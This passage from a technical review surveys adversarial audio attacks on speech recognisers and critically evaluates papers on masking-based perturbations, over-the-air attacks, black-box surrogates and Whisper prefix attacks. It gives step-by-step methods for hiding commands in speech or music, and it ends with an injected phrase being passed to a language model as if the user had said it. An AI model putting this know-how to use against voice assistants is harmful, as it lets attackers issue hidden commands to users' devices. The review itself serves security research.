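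Each extra character in the target text added about 0.1 dB of distortion, and using DeepSpeech's maximum of 50 characters a second raised the average to −18 dB. Hiding text in classical music took up to 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, with an average distortion of −20 dB. Silence was the easiest target, and a perturbation below −45 dB could make DeepSpeech return no text.

### A quieter perturbation for one decoder

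The CTC loss wastes some effort. If the target is "open" and the current transcript is "oven", only one letter is wrong, but the loss keeps rewarding changes that make the other three more certain. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a loss that drops to zero at any time step where the right character is already ahead:

ℓ = max(max_{k ≠ y′} p(k) − p(y′), 0).

(The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would reward the wrong characters.) This loss requires specifying which character belongs at each time step, so they took the timing from an attack that had already succeeded with CTC. They also gave each character its own weight, so that one difficult character would not force a larger change everywhere.

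The average distortion fell to −38 dB, an amplitude ratio of about 1 to 79. But the improvement is reliable only against a greedy decoder, which takes the most probable character at each step. Beam search, which compares several candidate transcripts, often returned one that was close to the target but not identical.

A little random noise destroyed the target transcript for all these perturbations, even when ordinary speech survived the same noise. The team could make a perturbation withstand such noise with about 10 dB more distortion, or MP3 compression with about 15 dB more. None of the examples worked through a loudspeaker, a problem the next section discusses.

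The method also worked on newer recognisers with some changes. Olivier and Raj found that the original version worked poorly on Whisper, mainly because the first piece of text was hard to change, so they doubled its weight in the loss. Across nine Whisper models, between 53% and 100% of attacks then produced "OK Google, browse to evil.com", at average SNRs from 27 to 41 dB. These rates are rough because they tested each model on only 17 recordings. They also say they counted only examples above 30 dB, yet two of the averages are below that.

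### What masks a sound

A limit on a perturbation's peak amplitude is the same at every moment and frequency. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) points out that such a limit tends to spread a small perturbation evenly through the recording. People may not notice the perturbation during a loud vowel, but in a pause there is no speech to mask it.

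Hearing has limits that an attacker can use more precisely. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, describe three:

- **The threshold in quiet** is the level a sound must reach before people can hear it with no other sound present. It is much higher at very low and very high frequencies.
- **Frequency masking** occurs when a loud sound raises the threshold for other sounds at nearby frequencies. A strong tone at 1,000 hertz can hide a weaker one just above it.
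- **Temporal masking** happens because hearing takes up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover from a loud sound. There is also a weaker effect just before the loud sound begins.

MP3 compression relies on the same limits. An encoder estimates the masking threshold at each moment and frequency, then saves space by storing less detail where people would not hear the loss. An attacker can put a perturbation in the same places because a recogniser still picks up energy below the threshold.

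### Keeping the changes near the threshold

Schönherr and colleagues used the MP3 thresholds to decide where gradient descent could change the sound. Their attack on Kaldi has five steps:

1. Calculate the threshold H(t, k) for every time t and frequency k in the original recording.
2. Choose when each sound of the target text should occur.
3. Run Kaldi's network and calculate the gradient back to the frequency spectrum.
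4. Compare the current perturbation with the threshold at every time and frequency, and shrink the gradient where little margin remains.
5. Update the recording and repeat from step 3.

The second step, forced alignment, chooses when each sound of the target text should occur. Many sequences of speech sounds lead Kaldi to the same text, because people can say a sentence quickly or slowly and stretch different parts of it. The alignment algorithm looks for the timing that best fits the sounds already in the recording. If it cannot find one, the attack divides the recording evenly among the target's sounds. With 500 steps of gradient descent and a moderate threshold setting, forced alignment reduced the WER against the target from 64.29% to 36.43% and made the perturbation less audible by the team's own measure.

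For the fourth step, let D be the level of the perturbation in decibels. The remaining margin is

Φ = H − D + λ,

where λ is an allowance for going over the threshold. The attack sets negative margins to zero and scales the rest to between 0 and 1, then multiplies the gradient by the result. (It also multiplies by a scaled copy of H, which favours places where the threshold is high.) If the perturbation is 10 dB below the threshold and λ is 20 dB, the margin is 30 dB and the attack can keep changing the sound there. If it is 25 dB above, the margin is −5 dB and the gradient becomes zero.

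Without the allowance, the attack rarely finds the target quickly. The team applied the same target text to 72 speech recordings. In the table, WER compares Kaldi's transcript with the attacker's text, so a low WER means the attack worked. The excess is the average amount by which the perturbation exceeded the threshold, counting places below the threshold as zero.

| Allowance | WER, 500 steps | WER, 1,000 steps | Excess, 1,000 steps |
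|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold used | 2.14% | 1.79% | 10.80 dB |
| 50 dB | 6.96% | 3.93% | 7.42 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 5.00% | 7.54 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 7.50% | 6.85 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 76.96% | 5.72 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 128.93% | 3.61 dB |

When the perturbation was not allowed to exceed the hearing threshold, Kaldi made more word errors than there were words in the target, which can happen when it still transcribes the original sentence. Even then, the perturbation exceeded the threshold in places, partly because a change at one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies. More steps made the attack more successful but also pushed the perturbation further above the threshold.

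### Where the 98% comes from

The abstract reports success in up to 98% of cases and less than two minutes of computing for a ten-second file, but these numbers come from different tests. The 98% matches a test on speech with a 40 dB allowance, where the attack failed in 2 of 100 cases. In that test, the attack could run for up to 5,000 steps, stopping as soon as Kaldi returned the exact text, and the target had at most six speech sounds per second of audio. The two-minute figure is for 500 steps.

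A 40 dB allowance lets the perturbation reach 10,000 times the threshold power before the gradient falls to zero. The average excess was much smaller, but the attack behind the headline result was still not confined to inaudible sound. Stricter settings could also work if the attacker spent more time. The worst result in the same test was 9 failures in 100, for music with no allowance.

A later test by some of the same researchers found that hiding the perturbation reduced the attack's success more than first reported. Eisenhofer and colleagues tried to make Kaldi transcribe 50 speech recordings as "send secret financial report", using up to 2,000 steps. The attack succeeded on all 50 without the hearing thresholds, but with them it succeeded on 28 at the best single step size and on 37 when the results from four step sizes were combined. Recordings of birds and music, which the 2018 paper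 had recommended as good cover, gave 5 and 3 successes out of 50. An attacker who can choose the recording, target and settings will do better than these averages, but 98% is a poor estimate of the success rate on an arbitrary file.

Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, found a similar trade-off in systems that remove noise from speech. They tried to make such a system output a different sentence, then transcribed the output with Whisper. With no limits on the perturbation, the WER against the attacker's sentence was only 2%, but the perturbation was louder than the original recording. A 20 dB masking allowance and a limit on total energy raised the WER to 20%, at an SNR of about 13 dB. Tightening the energy limit until the SNR reached 32 dB raised the WER to 117%, which meant the attack had effectively failed.

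### What Schönherr's listeners heard

Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests with headphones in a soundproofed room. In one, 22 people transcribed original and altered speech. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions, so the perturbations did not make the speech harder to understand. Nobody recovered the hidden text, and no listener recognised any speech when the team played the perturbation alone.

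The other test measured whether people could hear a difference. Thirty listeners rated several versions of each sound against the original from 0 to 100, and the team discarded the answers of three who had failed built-in checks. Listeners rated perturbations made with the thresholds clearly higher than those made without, but they usually rated the unaltered recording higher still. The main exception was one recording of birdsong, for which many people rated the altered versions about the same as the original.

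In these tests, people could not understand the hidden command, but they could often hear a change when they compared the audio with the original. The victim of an attack would rarely have the original. The tests included only examples that had succeeded within 500 steps, so examples with harder targets might sound worse.

### Fooling the recogniser first and hiding the noise later

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a recogniser from Google that uses an encoder and a decoder. They made audibility part of the loss instead of scaling the gradient:

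L = L_net(x + δ, y′) + α · L_mask,

where L_net measures the distance from the target text. The second part is the average, over all frequencies k, of

max(P_δ(k) − θ_x(k), 0),

where P_δ is the level of the perturbation and θ_x the masking threshold of the original recording. A perturbation below the threshold costs nothing, however close it comes. Above the threshold, the cost rises with every decibel.

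Minimising both parts from the start proved difficult, because the attack had to fool the network while pushing a large perturbation under the threshold, so the team split the work into two stages. The first ignores masking and looks for a perturbation with a small peak, much as Carlini and Wagner did. The second removes the limit on the peak and penalises audible noise, with a weight α that starts small. The program increases α every 20 steps if Lingvo still returns the target, and decreases it every 50 steps if Lingvo no longer does.

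This produced the exact target transcription for all 1,000 test recordings, which were again supplied as files. For comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the original recordings without error.

The team then recruited 80 people online, removed three who failed simple checks, and gave each person one of three tasks. The clips included some made with Carlini and Wagner's method, for comparison.

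| Task | Original | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Chose the original over the altered clip | – | 66% | 82% |
| Called the clip identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, so people who heard one clip at a time showed no clear sign of noticing the attack. When they could compare both clips, they scored 66%, which is better than chance. If they guessed whenever they could not tell, they could tell in about a third of trials. This was a demanding test for the attacker because people could replay the clips and improved slightly with practice. A version designed to keep working in simulated rooms was much easier to notice, with 83% of answers reporting noise.

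*E2E-VGuard* (2025) uses the same kind of masking penalty to hide perturbations that protect a person's recordings from voice cloning.

### What "imperceptible" can mean

A stronger perturbation can be harder to hear than a weaker one. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, compared an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's method with one that used a masking penalty from the start. The masked perturbations had an average SNR of 7.06 dB, against 22.74 dB for the others, so relative to the speech they had about 37 times the power. Yet 36% of answers called the masked clips clean, compared with 14% for the weaker perturbations. In direct comparisons, 44% called the masked clip identical to the original, and nobody said this of the weaker one. (The abstract says that masking improved the SNR, which contradicts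 the paper's own results.)

Listeners could still often hear the masked attack. They called 82% of the original clips clean, and they could pick out the original from a pair 80% of the time. The team had only 25 listeners, all colleagues or friends. The results are much worse for the attacker than Qin's, perhaps because the team did not begin by finding a small perturbation.

The common measures of audibility compare different things:

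| Measure | What it compares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Peak ratio | The largest samples of the perturbation and the recording | Everything except the peaks |
| SNR | Their total power | When the noise occurs, and at which frequencies |
| Segmental SNR | Their power in short pieces, averaged in decibels | The frequencies of the noise |
| Masking excess | The perturbation and a calculated hearing threshold | Differences between listeners, and errors in the hearing model |
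| Listening test | People's answers to a particular question | Whatever the question did not ask |

Segmental SNR is useful when a recording contains pauses. Suppose that a perturbation has a constant power of 1, and that the speech has a power of 1,000 in one half of a clip and 0.1 in the other. The overall SNR is 27 dB, which looks good. But the two halves have SNRs of 30 dB and −10 dB, and their average of 10 dB better reflects how exposed the noise is in the quiet half. Eisenhofer and colleagues used 16-millisecond segments, and the results of their listening test agreed with the measure.

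The calculated masking threshold depends on the hearing model. Qin and colleagues treated every masking sound as a pure tone, while Ettenhofer and colleagues also allowed for noise-like sounds, which mask differently. The threshold also depends on playback volume, which the audio file does not determine, so the attacker has to assume a level.

By a common rule, the SNR must be at least 20 dB for noise to be imperceptible. *SirenAttack* (2019) attributes the rule to the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry. The evidence here does not support using it to test audibility. Ettenhofer's weaker perturbations met this threshold on average, but no listener thought they were identical to the original. Schönherr's successful examples with a 20 dB allowance had an average SNR of 21.76 dB, and listeners usually rated them below the original.

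SNR remains popular because it is easy to calculate and gives each attack the same energy budget. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, use a 20 dB limit, arguing that limits on individual samples are a poor guide to what people hear. *TransferBreaker* (2026) tests attacks from 17 to 37 dB and treats SNR as a direct control on how noticeable they are.

How well signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) predicts people's ratings of altered speech depends on the kind of change. In *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), ratings improved steadily with SNR when the attack added noise, but did not follow SNR closely when it added environmental sounds or altered features of the speech.

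Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, asked 200 volunteers to judge altered music. The rank correlation between SNR and their ratings was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best existing measure reached 0.44 on an easier task, choosing which of two versions was closer to the original. But the alterations were simulated and included changes of pitch and speed, which SNR could not handle well because it compares recordings sample by sample. It may do better on the additive perturbations in this section.

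Anyone who needs to know whether people will notice an attack should therefore test it on listeners. Playing a single clip and asking a neutral question comes closest to the victim's situation, while playing the clip alongside the original shows whether listeners can hear any difference. What listeners know beforehand also matters. In *GhostPrefix* (2026), 20 people heard clips described as everyday environmental sounds, with no mention of an attack. Reporting the SNR and masking excess alongside the listening results makes attacks easier to compare, and a transcription test can show whether anyone understands the hidden text.

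### Which sounds change, and whose voice remains

A perturbation that people barely hear can still affect software that recognises speakers. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied Carlini and Wagner's objective to recordings of 109 English speakers, trying to make DeepSpeech output 16 target phrases. They then gave the original and altered recordings to two speaker-recognition models, ECAPA and ResNet. The table shows how often each model still matched the altered recording to the original speaker, at a threshold that would accept one impostor in a thousand.

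| Target text | Speakers tested | ECAPA | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "open the door" | 109 | 100% | 100% |
| "shhh she sees the sea fish" | 109 | 99% | 100% |
| "call emergency services" | 109 | 97% | 98% |
| "glib jocks quiz nymph to vex dwarf" | 95 | 84% | 96% |
| A 19-word sentence about a wizard and a frog | 81 | 44% | 72% |

The paper attributes the loss of identity partly to particular speech sounds. It reports that the attacks exploit confusions between consonants and push vowels towards the neutral "uh" in "about". It identifies hissing sounds such as "s" and "sh", the related "ch" and "j", and pairs such as "b" and "p" as especially unstable. Phrases with many vowels held up better.

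Target length would explain the results at least as well. The phrase about the sea fish is full of hissing sounds, but almost every altered recording still matched its speaker. "Do go big bag dig", a string of the supposedly unstable "b", "d" and "g" sounds, scored 100% with both models. The large drops came with long targets, which require more changes to the recording. The paper doesn't count which sounds replaced which, so it cannot separate the effect of the sounds from that of length.

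For short commands, the finding agrees with that of Abdullah and colleagues, who also found that distorted speech kept the speaker's identity. But the test favours a match because it compared each altered recording with its own original. A real voice check compares new speech with a sample from another occasion, so it might reject more of the altered clips.

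## Attacks through the air and without access to the model

In most of the attacks in the previous section, the recogniser received the perturbed audio as a file, and the attacker could calculate gradients through the whole model. An attacker targeting a smart speaker across a room must send the sound through a loudspeaker, the air and a microphone, without access to the model, which the manufacturer keeps secret. Different techniques address each of these problems, and the attacks that overcome both have worked mainly at short range.

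### What playback does to a perturbation

The microphone records

y = h ∗ (x + δ) + w = h ∗ x + h ∗ δ + w,

where ∗ is convolution, h is the combined impulse response of the loudspeaker, room and microphone, and w is noise. The speech and the perturbation pass through the same filter, but they don't suffer equally. Recognisers learn from many different recordings that a word is still the same word with an echo. Nothing in training teaches them to treat a perturbation this way, and gradient descent has tuned it to one exact input.

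Echoes do part of the damage. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so a reflection whose path is ten metres longer than the direct one arrives 29 milliseconds late. With a new frame every 10 milliseconds, the echo puts energy meant for one frame into the frame about three places later. Small loudspeakers and microphones also weaken some frequencies. Timing is another problem, because the first frame begins when the device starts recording, and the later frames then cut the perturbation at points the attacker did not plan for. (Playback disturbs deepfake classifiers too, but there it can help the attacker.)

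Qin and colleagues tested adversarial examples in simulated rooms. Their own masked examples and those of Carlini and Wagner had all worked as files, but none worked in the rooms. Recognition of ordinary speech degraded much less, with Lingvo's word error rate rising from 4.47% on clean files to 15.42% in the rooms.

### Optimising for many rooms at once

An attacker who does not know the room can minimise the average loss over many possible rooms:

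minimise E[ L(F(h ∗ (x + δ) + w), y′) ] + α‖δ‖,

where E is the average over impulse responses h from a chosen collection and over random noise w. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *IMPERIO*, borrowed the idea from work on images, in which researchers had made a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle. For sound, the procedure is:

1. Draw an RIR and some noise.
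2. Convolve the current recording with the RIR and add the noise.
3. Run the recogniser and calculate the loss for the target text.
4. Carry the gradient back through the convolution to the original samples.
5. Update the perturbation and start again with another room.

The fourth step is easy because convolution has a simple derivative, ∂y[n]/∂x[m] = h[n − m]. The attacker can treat the room as an extra layer in front of the recogniser.

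Averaging the loss over rooms changes which perturbations the attack selects. Suppose one change to the recording lowers the loss by 3 in room A but raises it by 2 in room B, while another lowers it by 1 in both. The average changes in loss are −0.5 and −1, so the attack selects the second change, even though the first works better in room A. A perturbation that works in many rooms usually has to be louder than one tuned to a single input.

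Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, tested how much room impulse responses (RIRs) contribute. They hid short phrases in music and attacked DeepSpeech using 615 measured RIRs, white noise, and a filter that kept the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz. With only the filter and the noise, "hello world" worked over the air, but the perturbations were louder than the music, with SNRs of −4.2 and −3.8 dB for the two pieces. Adding the RIRs raised the SNRs to 9.3 and 11.8 dB, so the perturbations needed about 22 and 36 times less power. The attack failed without either the filter or the noise.

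### Four attempts to survive a room

Four studies used this kind of averaging. Three played the sound through a real loudspeaker, while Qin and colleagues only simulated the rooms. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) is recent enough to cover a recogniser with a pretrained encoder. All four studies used white-box attacks and counted only exact transcripts as successes.

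| Study | Recogniser | Rooms in the optimisation | Test conditions | Success | Audibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech | 615 measured RIRs | Real playback in a meeting room, about 0.5 m; also FM radio | All plays of six selected examples | SNR 0.2 to 13.4 dB; 32–56% of listeners heard something abnormal |
| Qin and colleagues | Lingvo | 1,000 simulated rooms | 100 other simulated rooms, no playback | 63–65%, or 50% with masking | All listeners heard noise, or 83% with masking |
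| Schönherr and colleagues | Kaldi | Simulated rooms of many sizes | Real playback in a laboratory and three other rooms, 1 to 6 m | 0 to 5 of 20 examples per setting | Average segmental SNR 1.2 to 11.5 dB; no listening test |
| Protopopov | wav2vec 2.0 | Over 700 simulated rooms | Real playback to a laptop; distance and room size not reported | 4 of 10 plays of the best recording | Still heard as noise; no formal listening test |

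Yakura and Sakuma's perfect score depends on how they chose the examples. For each piece of music and target phrase, they saved 500 versions from different stages of the optimisation and played each one ten times, which took more than 18 hours. They then reported the least noisy version that had succeeded every time through both the loudspeaker and the radio. A version that works 90% of the time would succeed in 20 plays in a row about one time in eight, so some of the selected versions may be less reliable than their scores suggest. Playing them again after the selection would have shown whether they were.

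Yakura and Sakuma optimised this attack using room impulse responses from public databases, but they chose the winning versions by playing them in the test room and did not try them anywhere else. Schönherr and colleagues are therefore only partly right to object that the attack requires access to the victim's room. Yakura and Sakuma's listening test is more convincing. Each clip had 25 listeners, and none wrote down the hidden phrase, even after learning that the clip contained a voice. When the listeners could choose from eight phrases, at most two of the 25 picked the right one.

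Imperio, the attack by Schönherr and colleagues, had a much lower success rate, but they tested it in more varied conditions. They changed the laboratory's reverberation time (the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB) and the length of the simulated RIR. With 512-sample RIRs, which cover only the first 32 milliseconds of echoes at 16,000 samples a second, 5 of 20 examples worked at a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds and none worked at 0.65 seconds. With 8,192-sample RIRs, which cover about half a second, 2 of 20 examples worked at every reverberation time tested, but the calculation took four times as long and the perturbations were louder.

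Keeping the changes close to the threshold of hearing made the attack even harder. No example worked with the short room impulse responses (RIRs), and only 2 of 20 worked with the longest. In an office, one example made without the thresholds worked from outside the room, through an open door. Schönherr and colleagues argue that low success rates matter little because an attacker can make many examples and keep the best. This is a fair point about risk, although the attacker would need a realistic place to test them.

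Imperio's results also suggest that an attacker does not need to know the room. Adversarial speech examples designed for rooms in general had a WER of 42.2% against the target text, compared with 65.0% for those designed for the specific laboratory. Imperio concludes that the general attack is more likely to succeed. But across speech, music and birdsong, each version of the attack produced six fully successful examples out of 60, so the evidence does not show that knowing the room is a disadvantage.

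In Protopopov's tests on wav2vec 2.0, the best recording worked in 4 of 10 plays. Versions made without simulated rooms never worked. Those made without random timing shifts worked in 1 of 10 plays, and those made without the simulated loudspeaker and microphone worked in 2 of 10.

Protopopov also found that a stronger masking penalty made the attack more reliable, while Qin and colleagues and Imperio found the opposite. A likely reason is that the program raised the penalty only after the attack had succeeded in every simulated room, then kept optimising. The masked version had 11.5 hours of computing and the unmasked version one hour, so the extra time might explain the improvement. With ten plays per recording, chance could also account for some of the differences.

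### Searching with queries alone

An attacker who cannot see inside the model can sometimes learn from its answers. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

1. Make a set of copies of the recording, each with a little random noise.
2. Send every copy to the model and read the score for the target label.
3. Choose pairs of copies, favouring those with high scores, and combine each pair into a new copy.
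4. Add a little more random noise to the new copies and repeat.

The attack targeted a small classifier that recognises ten words, such as "yes", "no" and "stop". The team allowed up to 500 rounds and changed only the eight least significant bits of each 16-bit sample. The attack made the classifier output a chosen wrong word in 87% of 4,500 attempts. In a listening test, people still gave the original word for 89% of the altered clips.

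Each round needs one query per copy, so 20 copies would use 10,000 queries in 500 rounds. The search also depends on numerical scores, which the attacker uses to check whether a copy is getting closer to the target even when the label has not changed. Most speech services return only a transcript and perhaps a confidence value, which is much less informative. The attack also supplied its audio to the model as files, and choosing among ten labels is far easier than producing a sentence. Yakura and Sakuma note that a later version of the method, aimed at DeepSpeech, could produce target phrases of at most two words.

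### Building a copy of the target

Another approach spends the queries on a local copy, called a surrogate model. The attacker computes gradients on the surrogate and hopes that the resulting examples also fool the target, a property known as transferability. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil’s Whisper*, built surrogates of commercial recognisers in this way:

1. Synthesise the target commands in 14 voices, then vary their speed and add noise.
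2. Send them to the target service and keep those it transcribes correctly, usually with high confidence.
3. Train a small Kaldi model on these recordings and about seven hours of other speech.
4. Hide each command in a song, using both the small model and a larger public Kaldi model to guide the optimisation.

The ordinary speech in step 3 stops the small model from learning only the commands. The small model imitates the target on the command phrases, while the larger one adds more general knowledge of speech. Each surrogate required roughly 1,500 queries, using clips of about 25 seconds.

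In October 2019, the attack produced working files for all ten commands on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, but for only four on Amazon Transcribe. Examples made using only the larger Kaldi model worked for all ten commands on Google's model for phone calls, but for at most three on each of the other four models tested.

Over the air, 39 of 40 commands succeeded on Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft Cortana and Amazon Echo, where success meant that the device obeyed the command at least twice in up to 30 plays. By a stricter count, which also includes re-recorded clips sent to IBM's service, 38 of 50 commands worked in more than a third of plays. One command worked on an Echo from two metres away, and another worked on Cortana from 50 centimetres.

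Chen and colleagues also mixed ordinary synthetic commands into the same songs, at volumes that gave roughly similar success rates. On first hearing, 43% of listeners recognised more than half the words in these mixtures. No listener did so with the optimised versions, although two-thirds heard noise in them.

Attacks on commercial services can stop working without warning. Some of these examples also fooled Apple's Siri in January 2019 but not in July. The team suspected that Siri had begun to ignore speech with music in the background.

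### Matching features instead of a model

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KenKu*, avoided both surrogates and gradient estimates. Their attack, KenKu, starts with a song x and a synthetic recording y of the command, and looks for a perturbation that gives the song the command's features:

minimise D(MFCC(x + δ), MFCC(y)) + λ · P(δ),

where D measures the difference between the two sets of features, P penalises the perturbation, and λ sets the balance. No recogniser appears in this formula. Like the early hidden voice commands, the attack relies on the fact that many recognisers use MFCCs or closely related features.

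The attacker still needs queries to choose λ. Wu and colleagues used a binary search between 10 and 100 with ten test commands. Narrowing that range to a single unit takes about seven steps, so the search would need roughly 70 queries if each command is tried once per step. The same λ then worked for other commands on that service. Each example took about 30 seconds to make, while the optimisation-based attacks they compared it with took half an hour or more.

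The team reran three earlier attacks on the same services: Carlini and Wagner's attack, Devil's Whisper, and NI-Occam, which uses a public model and doesn't query the target. The table shows how many of ten commands worked in 2023 when sent to the services as audio files.

| Service | Carlini and Wagner | NI-Occam | Devil's Whisper | KenKu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
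| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Tencent | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| iFLYTEK | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

KenKu did much worse over the air. The team played the songs from a laptop to Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa on an iPhone 12, up to three times per command. On average, 60% of commands worked at 10 centimetres, 50% at 30 centimetres, and 16.7% at one metre. The team woke the assistants by pressing a button, so these figures do not reflect the difficulty of imitating a wake word.

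Only 44% of listeners thought the altered songs sounded normal, compared with 83% for unaltered songs, but only 1.6% could identify the command after one play. KenKu can also make a noise-like command without a song, which worked every time at 10 centimetres but only 26.7% of the time at one metre. These commands were poorly hidden, since people understood 46% of them on first hearing. The tests of Devil's Whisper and KenKu are more than three years old, and such results can go out of date quickly, as the Siri example shows.

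### Rebuilding the speech from altered features

In the attacks above, the attacker adds a perturbation directly to the waveform. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, instead changed the output of a pretrained speech encoder, then used a vocoder, a network that turns features into sound, to rebuild the recording:

x′ = V(E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1 ‖E(x)‖.

E is WavLM and V is the HiFi-GAN vocoder. The attack uses Whisper-small as a surrogate and takes 50 gradient steps to make the correct transcript less likely. Two penalties discourage rapid jumps in the features and extra high-frequency energy, which would sound unnatural. The team expected changes to these higher-level features to transfer better, because different recognisers rely on similar information about speech sounds.

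The attack is untargeted, makes no queries to the target and takes about ten seconds per recording. On English speech, it produced these WERs:

| Recogniser | WER after the attack |
|---|---|
| Whisper-small, the surrogate | 75.4% |
| Whisper-large | 53.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 42.1% |
| HuBERT with CTC | 39.8% |

Rebuilding speech with a vocoder caused few errors by itself. When the team removed the part of the loss that attacks the recogniser, the WER on Whisper-small was only 6.6%. Ten volunteers transcribed the attacked speech with a WER of 5.5%, and in 86% of paired comparisons they could not tell it from the original. The attack also got past defences that stopped most other attacks, with a WER of 71% on a Whisper-small trained on adversarial examples.

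In a small playback test, smartphones re-recorded 100 attacked sentences from three speakers. The WER was 78%, against 7% for ordinary speech recorded in the same way. Liao and colleagues don't say which recogniser transcribed these recordings, so the result may not show that the attack works when transfer and playback are combined. They did not test any commercial service.

### Why chosen transcripts transfer poorly

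Chen and colleagues compared the difficulty of attacking Google's speech recogniser with earlier work on images. They trained a surrogate of the recogniser on the answers to 5,100 queries. Used without the larger Kaldi model, the surrogate produced a working example for only one command in four. An earlier attack on commercial image classifiers had reached transfer rates of over 90% with 800 queries. This comparison exaggerates the difference between sound and images, because the image attack used handwritten digits and counted any wrong label as a success, whereas the speech attack had to produce an exact command.

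A targeted attack also has more chances to fail when the target is a transcript, because every word must be right. If each word of a five-word command had a 60% chance of transferring to another recogniser, independently of the others, the whole command would transfer only 8% of the time (0.6⁵). An untargeted attack needs only one wrong word. If each of the five words independently had a 60% chance of being misheard, at least one error would occur 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵).

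Timing also makes it harder to transfer an attack from one recogniser to another. An attack on a CTC recogniser makes particular characters score highest at particular time steps. Another recogniser may divide the sound differently, use pieces of words instead of letters, or rely more on the surrounding text, so an almost correct sequence can become a different sentence. An attack on an image classifier with ten labels doesn't have to preserve a sequence. Chen and colleagues also point to the many stages of a speech system, from feature extraction to the language model, where an attacker's guess about the target can be wrong.

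Even untargeted attacks can fail to transfer. Xie and colleagues used two CTC recognisers to build four black-box attacks, then tried them on Whisper-small. In all 12 configurations, the WER stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the normal 4%. One explanation they offer is that Whisper's encoder processes 30 seconds of sound together. Their perturbation covered three seconds, so Whisper could still use the clean speech on either side.

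Liao and colleagues had much better results in the opposite direction, from Whisper to CTC recognisers. But they rebuilt the whole recording instead of adding a limited perturbation to part of it, so the two studies do not show that one direction is easier. The conventional attacks Liao and colleagues used for comparison mostly transferred poorly between Whisper and CTC recognisers. How an attack changes the speech seems to matter a great deal, and a failed transfer test is weak evidence about attacks of another kind.

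### Whisper and recognisers with language models

Whisper's decoder bases each new token partly on the ones before it, so a short sound at the start of a recording can affect the whole transcript if it controls the first few tokens. Such a sound can also make the decoder produce the token that ends a transcript, after which Whisper transcribes none of the remaining speech.

A 2024 attack called Muting Whisper used this weakness to suppress transcripts by placing the same short sound before any recording. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) confirmed the effect and found that, for smaller Whisper models, the sound could be made less audible while keeping most of its effectiveness.

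*GhostPrefix* extends the idea from silence to chosen text. The attacker trains a sound of about one second, p, on many recordings at once:

minimise E[ L(F(p ⊕ x), y′(x)) ],

where ⊕ means "followed by" and the average is over different recordings x. The attacker does not need to know what the victim will say, but does need the model's weights, and each prefix in the main tests was made for one model. The target y′ can be a fixed sentence, or a fixed phrase followed by the correct transcript of whatever the victim says. To cause general errors instead, the attack pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal value.

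The tests covered 13 public models, including Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and Meta's Omnilingual ASR, which has CTC versions and versions with a language-model decoder. The table groups the recent results by what the attacker achieved. All of the attacks used file input.

| Result of the attack | Attack and recogniser | Access | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed transcript | Muting Whisper on Whisper-small, tested by Liao and colleagues | Model weights | 99.5% WER |
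| Wrong transcript | Feature-vocoder attack on Whisper-large | Whisper-small only | 53% WER |
| Wrong transcript | *GhostPrefix* on six Whisper models | Model weights | 100–103% WER |
| Wrong transcript | *GhostPrefix* on two Omnilingual models with language-model decoders | Model weights | 151–181% WER |
| Chosen phrase before the real transcript | *GhostPrefix* on all 13 models | Model weights | 92–100% success |
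| Entire transcript chosen | *GhostPrefix* on the eight models without CTC | Model weights | 84–99.6% success |

An empty transcript has a WER of exactly 100%, so Whisper's scores near that level do not show whether it produced nonsense or nothing. Only the tests that added an opening phrase included the CTC models. These models process the sound step by step and have no decoder that can stop early, so a short prefix has less control over what follows.

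Inserting a phrase also changed how some of the real speech was transcribed. Compared with the model's normal output, the rest of the transcript had a WER of 1–4% on the CTC models and 10–21% on the Whisper models, so a person reading the Whisper transcript might notice that something was wrong.

For playback, the team trained the prefixes with 271 measured RIRs, random filters and noise, and up to two seconds of silence on either side. They shaped the sounds to resemble a phone notification or a car horn. Over the air, the average success rate was 91.5% for an opening phrase and 89.5% for a complete transcript. These results are far better than Imperio's, but Imperio had a different task. It had to make the whole of a particular recording transcribe as a chosen sentence, while the prefix only has to take control of the decoder at the start. However, the prefix must come at the beginning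 of the recogniser's input, which limits when an attacker can use it.

An inserted phrase could also affect tools that use the transcript. One test phrase was "Give me a wrong answer", which a voice assistant could pass to a language model as if the user had said it. *GhostPrefix* reports that such changes altered the output of voice assistants and note-taking tools, in which a language model received false text from a recogniser.

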